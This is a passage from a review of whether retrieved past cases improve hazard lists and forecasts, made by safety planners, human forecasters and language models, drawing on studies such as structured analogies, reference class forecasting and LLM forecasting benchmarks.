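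Realism improved even though no search was used to choose the example reports, which matched the task only in their outcome. One likely reason is that the examples showed what these reports look like. The models were instructed to write an account of a plane crash even when the required outcome was a routine air traffic control advisory, and three real reports would have corrected that impression. A similar effect could explain part of the gains in every test that compares retrieval with providing no records. A model learns the form, vocabulary and usual content of the records even from random cases, but it can learn about the specific job only from matched ones.

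Resembling a real report is also a different goal from producing a better hazard list. Mascia and colleagues acknowledge that a scenario unlike anything in the test set may still be plausible. It would score poorly on their measure, although a hazard that nobody has yet recorded may be the one a planner most needs to know about.

### Would a stronger model still gain?

GLM-4-9B and the models that Zhao, Mascia and their colleagues used are small enough to run on an ordinary workstation. A much larger model has probably learned about more accidents in training and can probably follow a format without examples, so some of the gains above would shrink, especially those that came from learning what a report looks like. Gains from private records, such as the DOE reports that outsiders can't read, should last longer because no public model was trained on them. A stronger model may also make better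 use of a record, for example by identifying the mechanism that a benzene tanker and a muddy valve pit share.

GPT-5's results with the code of practice show that retrieval can still help a large model, at least with regulations. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine later models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 hazard analyses from a set of 3,000 from the car industry. All the cases concern one fault, a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, in different traffic situations. Each model had to describe what could happen and who was at risk, then rate how common the situation is, how severe the harm would be and how easily people could avoid it. A fixed table turns these three ratings into a safety class.

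Every model also received three earlier analyses of the same fault, retrieved from the same collection. These were much closer matches than a construction planner could usually expect. Each model was tested with two prompts, one of which also asked it to reason step by step. Sixteen of the eighteen combinations of model and prompt scored above 0.9 out of 1 at naming who was at risk, though the lowest scored 0.68. The models were poor at identifying the safety class. The best macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every class equal weight, was 0.261. A handful of simple rules that used no language model scored 0.171, higher than five of the eighteen combinations.

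Wu and colleagues call the models' hazard descriptions plausible, but in their own scoring no model got above 0.20 out of 1 for capturing the right chain of events in the right setting. In one example, the engineers describe a car that surges forward on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model describes a car that surges forward on a straight road and hits the vehicle ahead, leaving out the slope and the distance. The printed scenario doesn't mention a slope either, so the score may be too low. But it does give the distance, which affects whether the driver has time to brake.

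This judge deserves more trust than the one for HARNESS. Wu and colleagues compared its scores with certified engineers' scores on 180 outputs and found rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.95. They also repeated part of the check with a judge from a different company, in case the first one favoured models related to it, and found almost no difference.

The results show that recent models still have room to improve at hazard analysis, even when given close examples. They don't show how much the examples helped, because every model received them. Newer models may do better, and the results concern cars, which differ greatly from valve pits. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that a strong model's training already covers everything useful in the records.

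### What is known about planners

Accident records can reveal gaps in what experts have written down. Smetana and colleagues used a Pennsylvania safety manual that covers 47 road-maintenance activities. They could match most real accidents to these activities, but a substantial share came from work that the manual leaves out, such as milling and vibratory compaction. A planner would find no hazard list for those jobs in the manual, but might still recognize the hazards, since an experienced crew knows that a milling machine is dangerous.

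Zhao and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Olson and colleagues that a quarter of crews never plan before a task. Even a mediocre list of hazards might be an improvement for these crews, if someone reads it.

It would also help to know whether better planning prevents injuries. *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 utility and construction organisations in the United States and Canada. Trained safety professionals visited working sites and rated pre-job briefs, the short meetings in which a crew discusses the hazards of the work ahead. They also recorded how many high-energy hazards had a direct control. A hazard is high-energy if it involves more than 1,500 joules, roughly the energy of a 50-kilogram valve falling three metres. A direct control, such as a solid barrier, has to work even if a worker makes a mistake,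 so a warning sign doesn't count.

Organisations with better briefs controlled more of their high-energy hazards, and those that controlled more of them had fewer serious injuries and deaths over longer periods. This is consistent with crews avoiding injuries by discussing hazards and then controlling them, but Bayona and colleagues also found that organisations with fewer past injuries went on to have better briefs. A well-run company probably has good briefs, good barriers and few injuries, and a correlation across 31 organisations isn't enough to separate the effect of the briefs from that of being well run. The study measured the quality of the briefs, not the share of hazards that crews named, so we can't use it to estimate how many they miss unaided.

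Even if better briefs prevent injuries, a longer hazard list may not improve the brief. A supervisor who reads twenty hazards from a screen may lose the crew's attention sooner than one who asks what could go wrong with the hoist.

### False alarms and wrong instructions

In a hazard study known as HAZOP, a team goes through a process plant section by section and asks what would happen if conditions departed from the design, for example if there were no flow or too much pressure. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios that language models wrote were valid. At those rates, an engineer would have to check between 27 and 53 scenarios to find ten valid ones, which would take about 55 to 105 minutes at two minutes each. The proposed safeguards were also weighted heavily towards procedures, which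 depend on people following them.

Retrieval may also add false alarms. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-5 worked from photographs and the code of practice, its reports cited 88 per cent of the rules that applied, but only 57 per cent of the rules they cited were relevant. An inspector might accept that rate, because an unnecessary check takes minutes and a missed hazard can be fatal. But a crew that gets a list like this every morning will soon start to skim it, which makes the genuine warnings less useful too.

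Mistakes in the instructions are more dangerous than unnecessary warnings. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reports a survey by Tradesafe, a vendor of safety products. Of the workers surveyed, 36 per cent said they had seen AI-written safety documents with outdated requirements, vague or incorrect information, or missing steps, and 20 per cent said they had seen an adverse outcome linked to such an error. Only 23 per cent of safety professionals said that someone independently reviewed these documents before use. The survey relies on people's recollections and gives no comparable rate for documents written by people, which also contain mistakes, so it can't show that AI makes safety documents worse.

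The outdated requirements are a particular concern for systems that retrieve old records. A report from 1992 may describe a procedure that was correct then, and a model could copy it into a new plan with a citation that makes it look well supported. Trust is also a concern, since two-thirds of the frontline workers in the survey said they would trust a safety policy less if they learned that AI had helped write it.

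### The missing experiment

A fairly simple experiment could settle much of this. The same model would analyse each of a set of real work plans three times, once with no past cases, once with random cases and once with matched cases. The random and matched cases should come from the same database, predate the job, and be equal in number and similar in length. Planners could do the same test, except that each planner should see a given plan only once, because they would remember hazards from an earlier reading.

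Trained observers who haven't seen any of the lists then watch the jobs and record the hazards. For the valve pit they would need a gas meter, since bad air is invisible, and they should talk to the crew afterwards. An editor puts all the lists into one format and removes references to past cases, so the scorers can't tell which lists were made using them. The scorers also need to judge listed hazards that the observers didn't record, such as a second feed into the pipe, which is a real hazard even if it stayed shut that day.

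Suppose that each plan has ten real hazards and that the average results look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Cases supplied | Items listed | Real hazards found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Random | 14 | 7 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Matched | 20 | 8 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Comparing only the top and bottom rows would suggest that the search found two extra hazards per plan. The middle row shows that one of them came from seeing any cases at all, so the search itself added one hazard, along with five more false alarms. One more warning about untidy cables would hardly justify those false alarms, but a warning about a second feed into the pipe would. The scorers should therefore count high-energy hazards and other potentially fatal ones, such as bad air, separately.

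Counting hazards instead of accidents means the experiment needs fewer jobs, because every job has hazards and very few have accidents. The researchers can also warn the crew of any deadly hazard on the lists. A hazard still counts if the crew controls it, so the warning won't spoil the result as long as the observers also record hazards that the crew removed because of it.

Retrieval would be most likely to help if the records were private. DOE has private records, planners and a working system, so its laboratories would be a good place to compare matched cases with random ones. If matched cases did no better, HARNESS could replace its search with a few sample reports pasted into the prompt.

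## Do people forecast better when they compare a new case with past ones?

Nobody has run this experiment on work plans, but researchers have run simpler versions in other fields. They asked people to predict the outcome of a conflict, a large project or a political event, with and without a method for using past cases, and then checked their predictions. Past cases usually seemed to help, though often by less than the headline figures.

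### Structured analogies

A manager facing a strike may think only of the last one. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) proposes a more disciplined procedure. Experts list the similar cases they can think of, rate how similar each is to the new case, and match each past outcome to one of the new case's possible outcomes. An administrator, rather than the experts, then derives a forecast from these answers.

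Suppose a city's bus drivers threaten to strike, and an expert comes up with three past disputes (all invented):

| Past dispute | Similarity out of 10 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tram drivers, same city | 7 | Strike |
| Bus drivers, another city | 5 | Settlement |
| Refuse collectors, same city | 3 | Settlement |

The closest case points to a strike, but adding up the similarity ratings favors a settlement by 8 to 7. The administrator therefore has to choose the rule before seeing the answers. Otherwise, opinion can also affect the forecast through the choice of rule.

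Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight conflicts. Unaided experts correctly predicted the decision 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance, while experts using structured analogies did so 46 per cent of the time. The doctoral research on this method involved 41 experts, who made 60 solo forecasts with structured analogies and 96 without. If the published percentages are based on roughly these numbers of forecasts, the 14-point gap has a margin of error of about 16 points, and having only eight conflicts adds further uncertainty. The method probably helped, but the experiment was too small to be sure.

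In the same comparison, students who role-played the conflicts predicted the decisions more accurately than experts who used analogies. The nearest equivalent for a valve pit would be a dry run, in which the crew walks through the job at the surface before anyone climbs down. A dry run needs no database, and it would be a good alternative to include in any test of whether retrieved incidents improve forecasts.

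*Elusive Conflict Experts*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a test in which novices forecast decisions in conflicts. Those who had to assume that there were 100 similar situations and say how often each decision would occur were no more accurate than those who just picked the most likely decision. Imagining similar cases is apparently not enough, and people may need to recall real ones. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that unaided experts on conflicts were right in 28 per cent of their 68 high-confidence forecasts and 41 per cent of their 35 low-confidence ones. The samples are small, but they give no reason to think that planners could safely skip the records when they feel sure.

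### Who could think of two analogies?

The highest figure that Green and Armstrong report, 60 per cent, is for forecasts by experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Nobody assigned experts to this group, so the figure doesn't establish that these conditions improve forecasts. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, the earlier working paper (Green and Armstrong, 2004), describes these experts as "independently able" to think of the cases.

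The experts who thought of several analogies may have been better forecasters to begin with. There is some evidence against this. Experts with more experience did no better than others when they forecast these conflicts unaided, and the thesis *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* found no apparent effect of expertise on accuracy. A more worrying possibility is that their conflicts were easier to forecast. A dispute that reminds someone of several others is probably typical, and typical disputes tend to end in typical ways. To separate the effect of the analogies from the ease of the conflict, researchers would have to give analogies to a randomly chosen group of experts and not to the rest.

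A database search can give a planner with a poor memory as many analogies as one with a good memory, but not direct experience of the past cases. The selection problem can also recur in another form, because a plan with many close matches in the database is probably for an ordinary job, with hazards that any planner would list. If HARNESS wrote better reports for well-matched plans than for poorly matched ones, researchers could not conclude that the matches were the reason.

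### One space mission

A later test concerned megaprojects, which are very large, expensive projects such as the Olympic Games. In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis, Karami and colleagues (2019) gave MBA students a disguised description of a real space mission and asked them to forecast how it went. They call the students semi-experts because all had at least three years of industrial experience. There were 55 participants according to the abstract, but only 53 appear in the results.

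Everyone correctly predicted that the probe would take close-up pictures and would not find water. The hard question was what share of five scientific objectives the mission would achieve. The students chose from five ranges, so a random guess had a 20 per cent chance of being right.

| Method | When and how long | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | First day, 5 minutes | 22.64% |
| Analogies, with the student making the final forecast | Two days later, 15 minutes | 27.27% |
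| Groups of six or seven, using analogies | Seven days after the start, about two hours | 57.14% |

The share of correct answers rose from 22.64 per cent to 27.27 per cent in the second round, apparently because nine fewer people answered. The first figure is 12 correct answers out of 53. Up to 45 students took part in the second round, and 27.27 per cent fits 12 correct answers out of 44. Litsiou and colleagues describe the rise as an improvement of about 20 per cent, but the number of correct answers seems not to have changed.

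This study adds almost nothing to the case for analogies. The groups did much better, but 57.14 per cent is four groups out of seven. Their members were answering the question for the third time, and they had far more time to think, laptops and an internet connection. Any of these could have helped, as could the discussion, although collaboration made no difference in Green and Armstrong's experiment. And because there was only one mission, a method that just made people more hopeful would have scored well if the mission succeeded.

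### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) suggest in *Timid choices and bold forecasts* that people need prompting to use past cases because decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They take the inside view, forecasting by imagining how the plan itself will unfold. A forecaster who takes the outside view ignores most of the plan's details and looks at how similar ventures turned out.

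Kahneman gives the example of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, was then asked about comparable teams and recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The expert had known this but had not used it in the first estimate. The team carried on and took eight more years.

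*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells this story and describes a formal version of the outside view, called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of similar finished projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and estimates where the new project falls in it. For British roads, the class contained 172 projects, and 80 per cent of them overran their budgets by no more than 32 per cent. A planner who will accept a one-in-five chance of an overrun therefore adds 32 per cent to the estimate, so £100 million becomes £132 million.

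The consultants Ove Arup applied the method to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh in 2004. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies and optimism, for a total of £319 million. Using data from past rail projects, Arup estimated that a budget of £357 million would have only a 50 per cent chance of being enough, and that an 80 per cent chance would require £400 million. Flyvbjerg's account doesn't give the line's final cost, so the example shows how the method works but not whether its forecast was accurate.

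### Does the outside view beat other methods?

Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, tested reference class forecasting mainly against Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model of the project many times with random variations, and earned value management, which projects the final cost and duration from the progress so far. Reference class forecasting performed best for both cost and time. However, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles, describe this as a comparison on a single construction project. The method did better than the others only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.

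A larger test gave more modest results. In *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam grouped 52 real projects by up to six properties, such as industry and size. Correcting each forecast by the expected error in its class improved accuracy by an average of 4.30 percentage points for time and 2.58 for cost. When they also corrected for the spread of past errors, the forecasts became less accurate than the originals, by 6.36 points for time and 4.06 for cost. They suspect that the larger correction turned optimism into pessimism. The alarmed forecaster in the valve-job example also overcorrected. A system that raises its estimate after every frightening record could be less accurate than a planner who reads no records.

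Cantarelli and colleagues found mostly favourable studies, with some exceptions. Iceland's road authority had little to gain from the method, probably because its forecasts were already fairly accurate. A study of 420 public buildings in Turkey found that reference classes gave the best forecasts before the design stage, but statistical models did better once a detailed design existed. So past cases seem to help most when forecasters are biased or know little about the new project. They may help less with a JSA, because the work plan is usually quite detailed by the time a supervisor writes one. These studies don't show whether supervisors underestimate hazards as consistently as promoters underestimate costs, and some of the method's critics doubt that bias is the main cause of overruns even in large projects.

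In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) found that a whole reference class worked better for private-equity investments than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. In a second test, giving more weight to the most similar films produced better revenue forecasts than regression models did. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes what appears to be the investment experiment. The investors expected a return of about 50 per cent, more than double the return on the most similar past investments. The investment was still running at the time, so the comparison shows that their forecast was out of line with past results, but not that it was wrong.

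The same article quotes the head of a film studio who typically used one past film to forecast revenue, and never more than two. A search that returns five incident reports is slightly better, since it provides more cases and doesn't depend on what the planner happens to remember. But five vivid reports are still too few to show the distribution of outcomes.

### An hour of training

The strongest evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or none, then scored their forecasts on 100 to 150 political and economic questions a year. The training, which took no more than an hour, taught people to look for reference classes and start from base rates. It also included other advice, such as averaging several estimates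 and watching for common biases.

| Tournament year | Brier score without training | Brier score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These scores use the original Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2, so they should be halved before comparison with the scores for the valve jobs. The gains are small but recurred in all four years, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the trained forecasters were better to begin with.

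It is harder to say how much of the gain came from comparison classes. In the first year, another group learned to work through scenarios, question assumptions and consider best and worst cases, but not to use comparison classes. It improved by 11 per cent, as much as the group that had learned about them. The later courses combined both kinds of advice.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principles they had used in explaining a forecast. They ticked comparison classes for 580 explanations, and the related forecasts had a mean standardised score of 0.17, where lower is better. The mean was 0.42 for all explanations with a ticked box and 0.49 for those of untrained forecasters. The standardisation compares each forecast with others on the same question, so a run of easy questions can't explain the result. But forecasters weren't randomly assigned to use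 comparison classes, and careful people may be more likely to look for them. Comparison classes are the best candidate for explaining why the training helped, but these results don't show that they caused the improvement.

### Picking the analogy that suits

One objection is that people can choose analogies to fit a conclusion they have already reached. For example, a supervisor who wants the water back on by morning can cite fifty pit entries that went well, while a safety officer who wants to stop the job can cite the Oklahoma case.

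In a later project, Green and Armstrong used 26 past alarms about environmental and health dangers to forecast the outcome of the alarm over global warming. They asked experts with different viewpoints to suggest cases, screened the cases against set criteria, and derived the forecast with a mechanical rule fixed in advance. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but disputed much of the coding in the two cases he knew well. For radon gas in homes, the code for the accuracy of the original warning implied that radon exposure saves lives. A commenter on the post noticed that none of the 26 warnings had been coded as accurate. The mechanical rule did not protect the forecast from such problems, because people chose and coded the cases that went into it.

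Retrieval software can apply a fixed rule earlier, when someone would otherwise choose the cases. HARNESS uses the same similarity cut-offs for every plan, even when the supervisor is in a hurry. This removes the easiest way to cheat and also helps honest planners who remember cases selectively. Servranckx and colleagues similarly point out that project managers can reintroduce the inside view if they choose the properties that define a similar project.

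Even with a fixed rule for selecting past cases, people can influence which ones are found. A supervisor can describe the job as "valve maintenance" instead of "confined-space entry", or keep rewording the search until the results look mild. The results also depend on which databases someone chose to load and how the writer of each report described the cause. An employer could stop supervisors from steering the search by having the software build it from the approved plan, fixing the number of results and logging every search. The wording of old reports would be harder to correct.

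### What carries over to hazards

In the conflict, megaproject and tournament studies, researchers could check what happened in every case, and the analogies had different outcomes. Some disputes, for example, ended in strikes and others in settlements. Incident databases leave out the jobs that went right. If an administrator applied structured analogies to five OSHA severe injury reports, every analogy would end in a severe injury, so the procedure would forecast one on every job, however good the plan. It could still help predict which kind of accident is most likely if one happens.

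The outcomes were also fairly common. All 172 road projects had a final cost, so each one added to the distribution. At the water department's rate of one incident in 500 pit entries, a class of 172 entries would have a 71 per cent chance of containing no incidents, and the forecaster would learn very little from it.

Reference class forecasting also doesn't predict the particular events that will cause trouble. Flyvbjerg presents this as a strength, since forecasters can't be wrong about events they don't try to predict, though he accepts that the method may miss extreme outcomes with no precedent. The tram's promoter could use it to estimate another £100 million in costs without knowing whether the money would go on moving a gas main or on lawyers. That is enough to set a budget, but a crew needs to know about the gas main to choose a control for it. A JSA is designed to take the inside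 view, going through the job step by step, and the scenario training in the tournament suggests that careful work of this kind has value too.

The evidence on human forecasters therefore supports using past cases to estimate probabilities more than to list hazards, but current retrieval systems mostly produce hazard lists. Reading five detailed accident narratives may even strengthen the inside view, because the planner can imagine each accident happening in the pit.

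An employer could match the conditions of these experiments more closely by recording every job and forecasting something more common than an injury. Suppose the water department logs all its pit entries and finds that one in ten fails its first air test. A class of 172 entries would then contain about 17 failures, enough for the department to estimate a rough failure rate and perhaps to notice that pits near a sewer fail more often than other pits.

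## Does retrieved material make language-model forecasts more accurate?

In a similar test on world events in 2024, a language-model system by Halawi and colleagues that searched the news before forecasting came close to the accuracy of human crowds on forecasting platforms. A larger comparison, *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave 12 models 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket that began and ended between March and the end of May 2026, after the models' training. Each model forecast each event on several dates, for a total of 797 event-date pairs, and made four forecasts per pair. The models answered from memory in one condition, and in the other they could run calculations and search 18.8 million news articles, limited to those dated no later than the forecast.

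| Forecaster | Brier score, no search | Brier score, with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.698 | 0.564 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.708 | 0.586 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.725 | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.762 | 0.603 |
| GLM-5 | 0.731 | 0.625 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.773 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.759 | 0.639 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.758 | 0.654 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.805 | 0.655 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.882 | 0.695 |
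| gpt-oss-120b | 0.896 | 0.699 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Market prices | 0.498 | 0.498 |

These scores run from 0 to 2, and most of the events had more than two possible outcomes, so the last two rows are a better comparison than the scores in earlier sections. Every model's score improved with search, by between 0.10 and 0.20. Without search, four of the 12 models did worse than a forecaster who gave every outcome the same probability. With search, all 12 beat that forecaster, but none matched the market.

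The test somewhat favored search, because Ye and colleagues kept only events for which the archive held enough evidence for an informed forecast. The models with search also had more steps to work in and could run code. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for such systems mixed, partly for this reason, and recommends testing each component separately. Still, the articles themselves probably account for most of the gain. With search, the average score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, while scores from memory stayed near 0.769. Between one forecast date and the next, scores improved by 0.071 when a lot of new evidence had appeared and by 0.007 when little had.

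### The answer is in the news but not in the database

This pattern is discouraging for incident databases. The articles concerned the event in question, whereas an incident record concerns some other job.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, measured how much this difference could matter. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast, using open-ended questions with short answers. The model was right 86 to 94 per cent of the time when the retrieved articles mentioned the correct answer and 26 to 33 per cent of the time when they didn't, depending on the set of questions. An article can mention the answer without revealing the outcome. If it lists three candidates for a job, for example, the model only has to pick one of three. Part of the gap may also come from easier questions, since journalists tend to write about the favourite.

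A database of past incidents never contains the answer for a new job, because nobody has done the job yet. No record shows whether the air in a particular muddy valve pit will become dangerous on Tuesday, which is what a probability forecast has to estimate. A record can still help the model list hazards, as the list of candidates does, by supplying possibilities to consider. For example, the report on the benzene tanker gives the model "gas released from sludge", and the model then has to judge whether that applies to the pit.

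Past cases can help even when they don't contain the answer. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tests forecasts of how a series of measurements will respond to an intervention. On futures the benchmark classes as novel, Claude Opus 4.8's skill score rose from 24 to 58 per cent as its prompt included more past events, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 19 to 42 per cent. But a series of measurements shows what followed each event, whether good or bad, while incident records mainly cover bad outcomes.

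Accurate records might also correct a model's false memories. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) checked whether four recent models remembered the outcomes of the ten past questions most similar to each new one. Forecasts were worse where a model confidently misremembered those outcomes, and this link was about three times as strong as the one for outcomes it didn't remember. This is a correlation, and the researchers didn't test whether supplying the true outcomes would improve the forecasts. Still, it is one of the better reasons to expect records of past incidents to help a model that remembers them imperfectly.

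### When more text makes a forecast worse

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found much less benefit from news. They gave 150 yes-or-no questions to four models from 2025, including GPT-5, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets per question. The questions were divided into six categories of 25, so the four models together gave 100 answers per category in each condition.

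| Category | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47 | 59 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 |
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 |

In total, the models gave 382 correct answers out of 600 without news and 373 with it. Accuracy is the safer measure because some of the published Brier scores can't be right. GPT-4.1 answered 88 per cent of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, so its Brier score could be at most 0.34, but the published score is 0.40. The model may have reported its confidence in the answer "no" when the score should have been calculated from the probability of "yes".

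Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which news misled the models. The first is recency bias. A model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on 13 June, then reversed its forecast after reading about record highs. The second is rumour anchoring, in which headlines about a likely rise in tariffs led a model to predict that the rise would happen by the end of June. The third is definition drift. When asked when applications to MATS would open, a model correctly interpreted MATS as an academic programme, but switched to the Mid-America Trucking Show after reading snippets about it.

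Incident records could cause all three errors. A report of last week's dropped load may make every lift look dangerous, and an early report may name a suspected cause that investigators later reject. A search for "hot tap", the pipeline term for a connection cut into a pipe that is still under pressure, could return reports of people scalded by tap water.

Other tests also found little or no gain. In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025), GPT-4 forecast the course of conflicts in five countries, and retrieval lowered its accuracy in four and left it unchanged in one. Accuracy is a poor guide for at least Sudan, where the figures imply that GPT-4 without retrieval gave the same answer every time and was right 75 per cent of the time because the situation rarely changed. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-oss-120b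 an average of 73.5 web pages per question, none with information from after the question opened. Its Brier score was 0.242, against 0.244 with no pages and 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time.

The same model gained more from retrieval than any other model in Forecast-Dojo, where it chose its own searches and could read news published during the event. El Lahib and colleagues instead gave it many pages from before the question opened. Retrieval for a work plan is more like their setup, since nothing about the job is in the news.

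A model may also rely on false material. Sarfati and colleagues added one fabricated article to each of 489 questions, and in 81 per cent of cases an 8-billion-parameter forecaster used the false evidence and cited it. When removing a real article clearly changed the forecast, the written reasoning stayed the same in 23 per cent of cases. A planner therefore can't assume that the records a model cites are the ones that influenced its forecast, although a larger model may be better at rejecting false evidence and explaining its forecasts.

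### Asking for a base rate

A simpler option than retrieval is to tell the model to think about past cases. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 37 such instructions with a plain request for a probability. They used 100 questions and four models from 2024, without search. They analysed the results in two ways, so each instruction has two estimates of its effect.

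| Instruction | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 to −0.019 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 to −0.016 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 to −0.009 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.025 to +0.030 |

The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so the first two instructions improved them by roughly 5 to 9 per cent. This is similar to the gain from an hour of training in the forecasting tournament, but less certain, because both improvements were statistically significant only in the simpler of the two analyses. The improvement from the instruction about several reference classes was not significant in either analysis. When Schoenegger and colleagues combined the first two instructions in a second study, the improvement in the main analysis was only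 0.004.

One likely reason for the small gains is that the models had to recall or guess the base rate. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, had the model calculate one from data instead, wherever a suitable formula existed. The model then lists relevant facts that the calculation left out and gives each a multiplier, and the software combines them as odds:

final odds = base odds × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × …

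Suppose one pit in ten fails its first air test, so the odds of failure are 1 to 9. This pit is next to a sewer and smells of rotten eggs. If each of these facts doubles the odds, the odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 31 per cent. But the smell probably comes from the sewer, so doubling twice would count the same cause twice. Cao and colleagues' method requires the model to merge such facts, so the odds double only once, to 2 to 9, or 18 per cent.

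On questions that resolved in April and May 2026, this procedure gave GPT-5.4 better Brier scores than searching the web and reasoning in prose did. The score improved from 0.1342 to 0.1225 on Polymarket and from 0.1028 to 0.0870 on Kalshi, another prediction market. Both new scores were also better than those of the markets' own prices. On Polymarket, the gain was largest for cryptocurrencies (0.1599 to 0.1257) and tiny for sports (0.2538 to 0.2517). A record of cryptocurrency prices includes the days when nothing happened, so a program can calculate a base rate from it.

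*SocietyBench* (2026), a test of forecasts about social events, included a baseline that always answered with the frequency of similar past events. The baseline scored 53.8 for calibration, at least 8 points below every language model. It is therefore sensible for a safety planner to calculate the base rate first and then adjust it for the details of the plan, rather than use the rate alone.

### When every retrieved case ended badly

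Each incident record also includes an outcome, and a model may follow the outcomes more than the facts. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of outcomes and facts separately in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. A model had to approve or deny a request, such as a refund, under a written policy, with three past cases to consult. The main experiment used 65 requests under nine policies adapted from real ones. Every request was a close call that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in some trials and denied in others.

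The past cases were near-copies of the request, with a few details changed so that the policy favoured either approval or denial. Yao and colleagues then changed only the recorded decisions. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request.

| Decision recorded on the three past cases | Their facts favour approval | Their facts favour denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
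| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Without any past cases, it approved 55.1 per cent. Switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 41.7 percentage points on average. The effect was 32.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 30.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5 on a separate set of invented policies. For one computer-game refund, DeepSeek's approvals rose from none in six tries to all six.

The facts of past cases had the opposite effect. When shown past cases without their decisions, DeepSeek approved the new request 26.2 percentage points less often if those cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial. The request may have looked weak beside the cases that deserved approval. The effect was about as large on requests that human judges approved as on those they denied, so the past cases weren't simply correcting DeepSeek's mistakes.

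In an incident database, nearly every outcome is bad. If "worker collapsed" affects the model the way "deny" does, those outcomes will raise its estimate of the danger. The facts could lower the estimate, because a plan with one air test looks careful beside a report of a crew that never tested. The closest equivalent in the table is the bottom right cell, where both the facts and the decisions were unfavourable and approvals fell to 28.7 per cent. That suggests the model would rate the danger higher overall, at least when the old jobs are nearly identical to the new one.

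Most retrieved incidents won't be near-copies of the new work plan. When Yao and colleagues showed DeepSeek near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell to 9.0 points, while the effect of the facts was still 22.3. An incident from a loosely similar job might therefore make a mediocre plan look safe. Yao and colleagues tested approval decisions, not hazard forecasts, so someone should run the same test on work plans, changing only the last line of each retrieved record from "worker collapsed" to "job completed".

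Yao and colleagues also tried a remedy for wrong decisions in the records, in which a model decides each past case again from its facts and its answer replaces the stored one. To test this, they flipped a quarter of the stored decisions at random, which shifted new decisions by 15.7 points. Four versions of the remedy reduced this shift by an estimated 31 to 50 per cent, short of the 70 per cent they had aimed for, partly because the checking model also made errors. In a further analysis that counted only shifts in the direction of the flipped decisions, the remedy removed about two-thirds or more of the effect. Hiding the stored decisions worked about as well as the remedy when the flips were random, but worse when they were concentrated in the cases that the search ranked highest.

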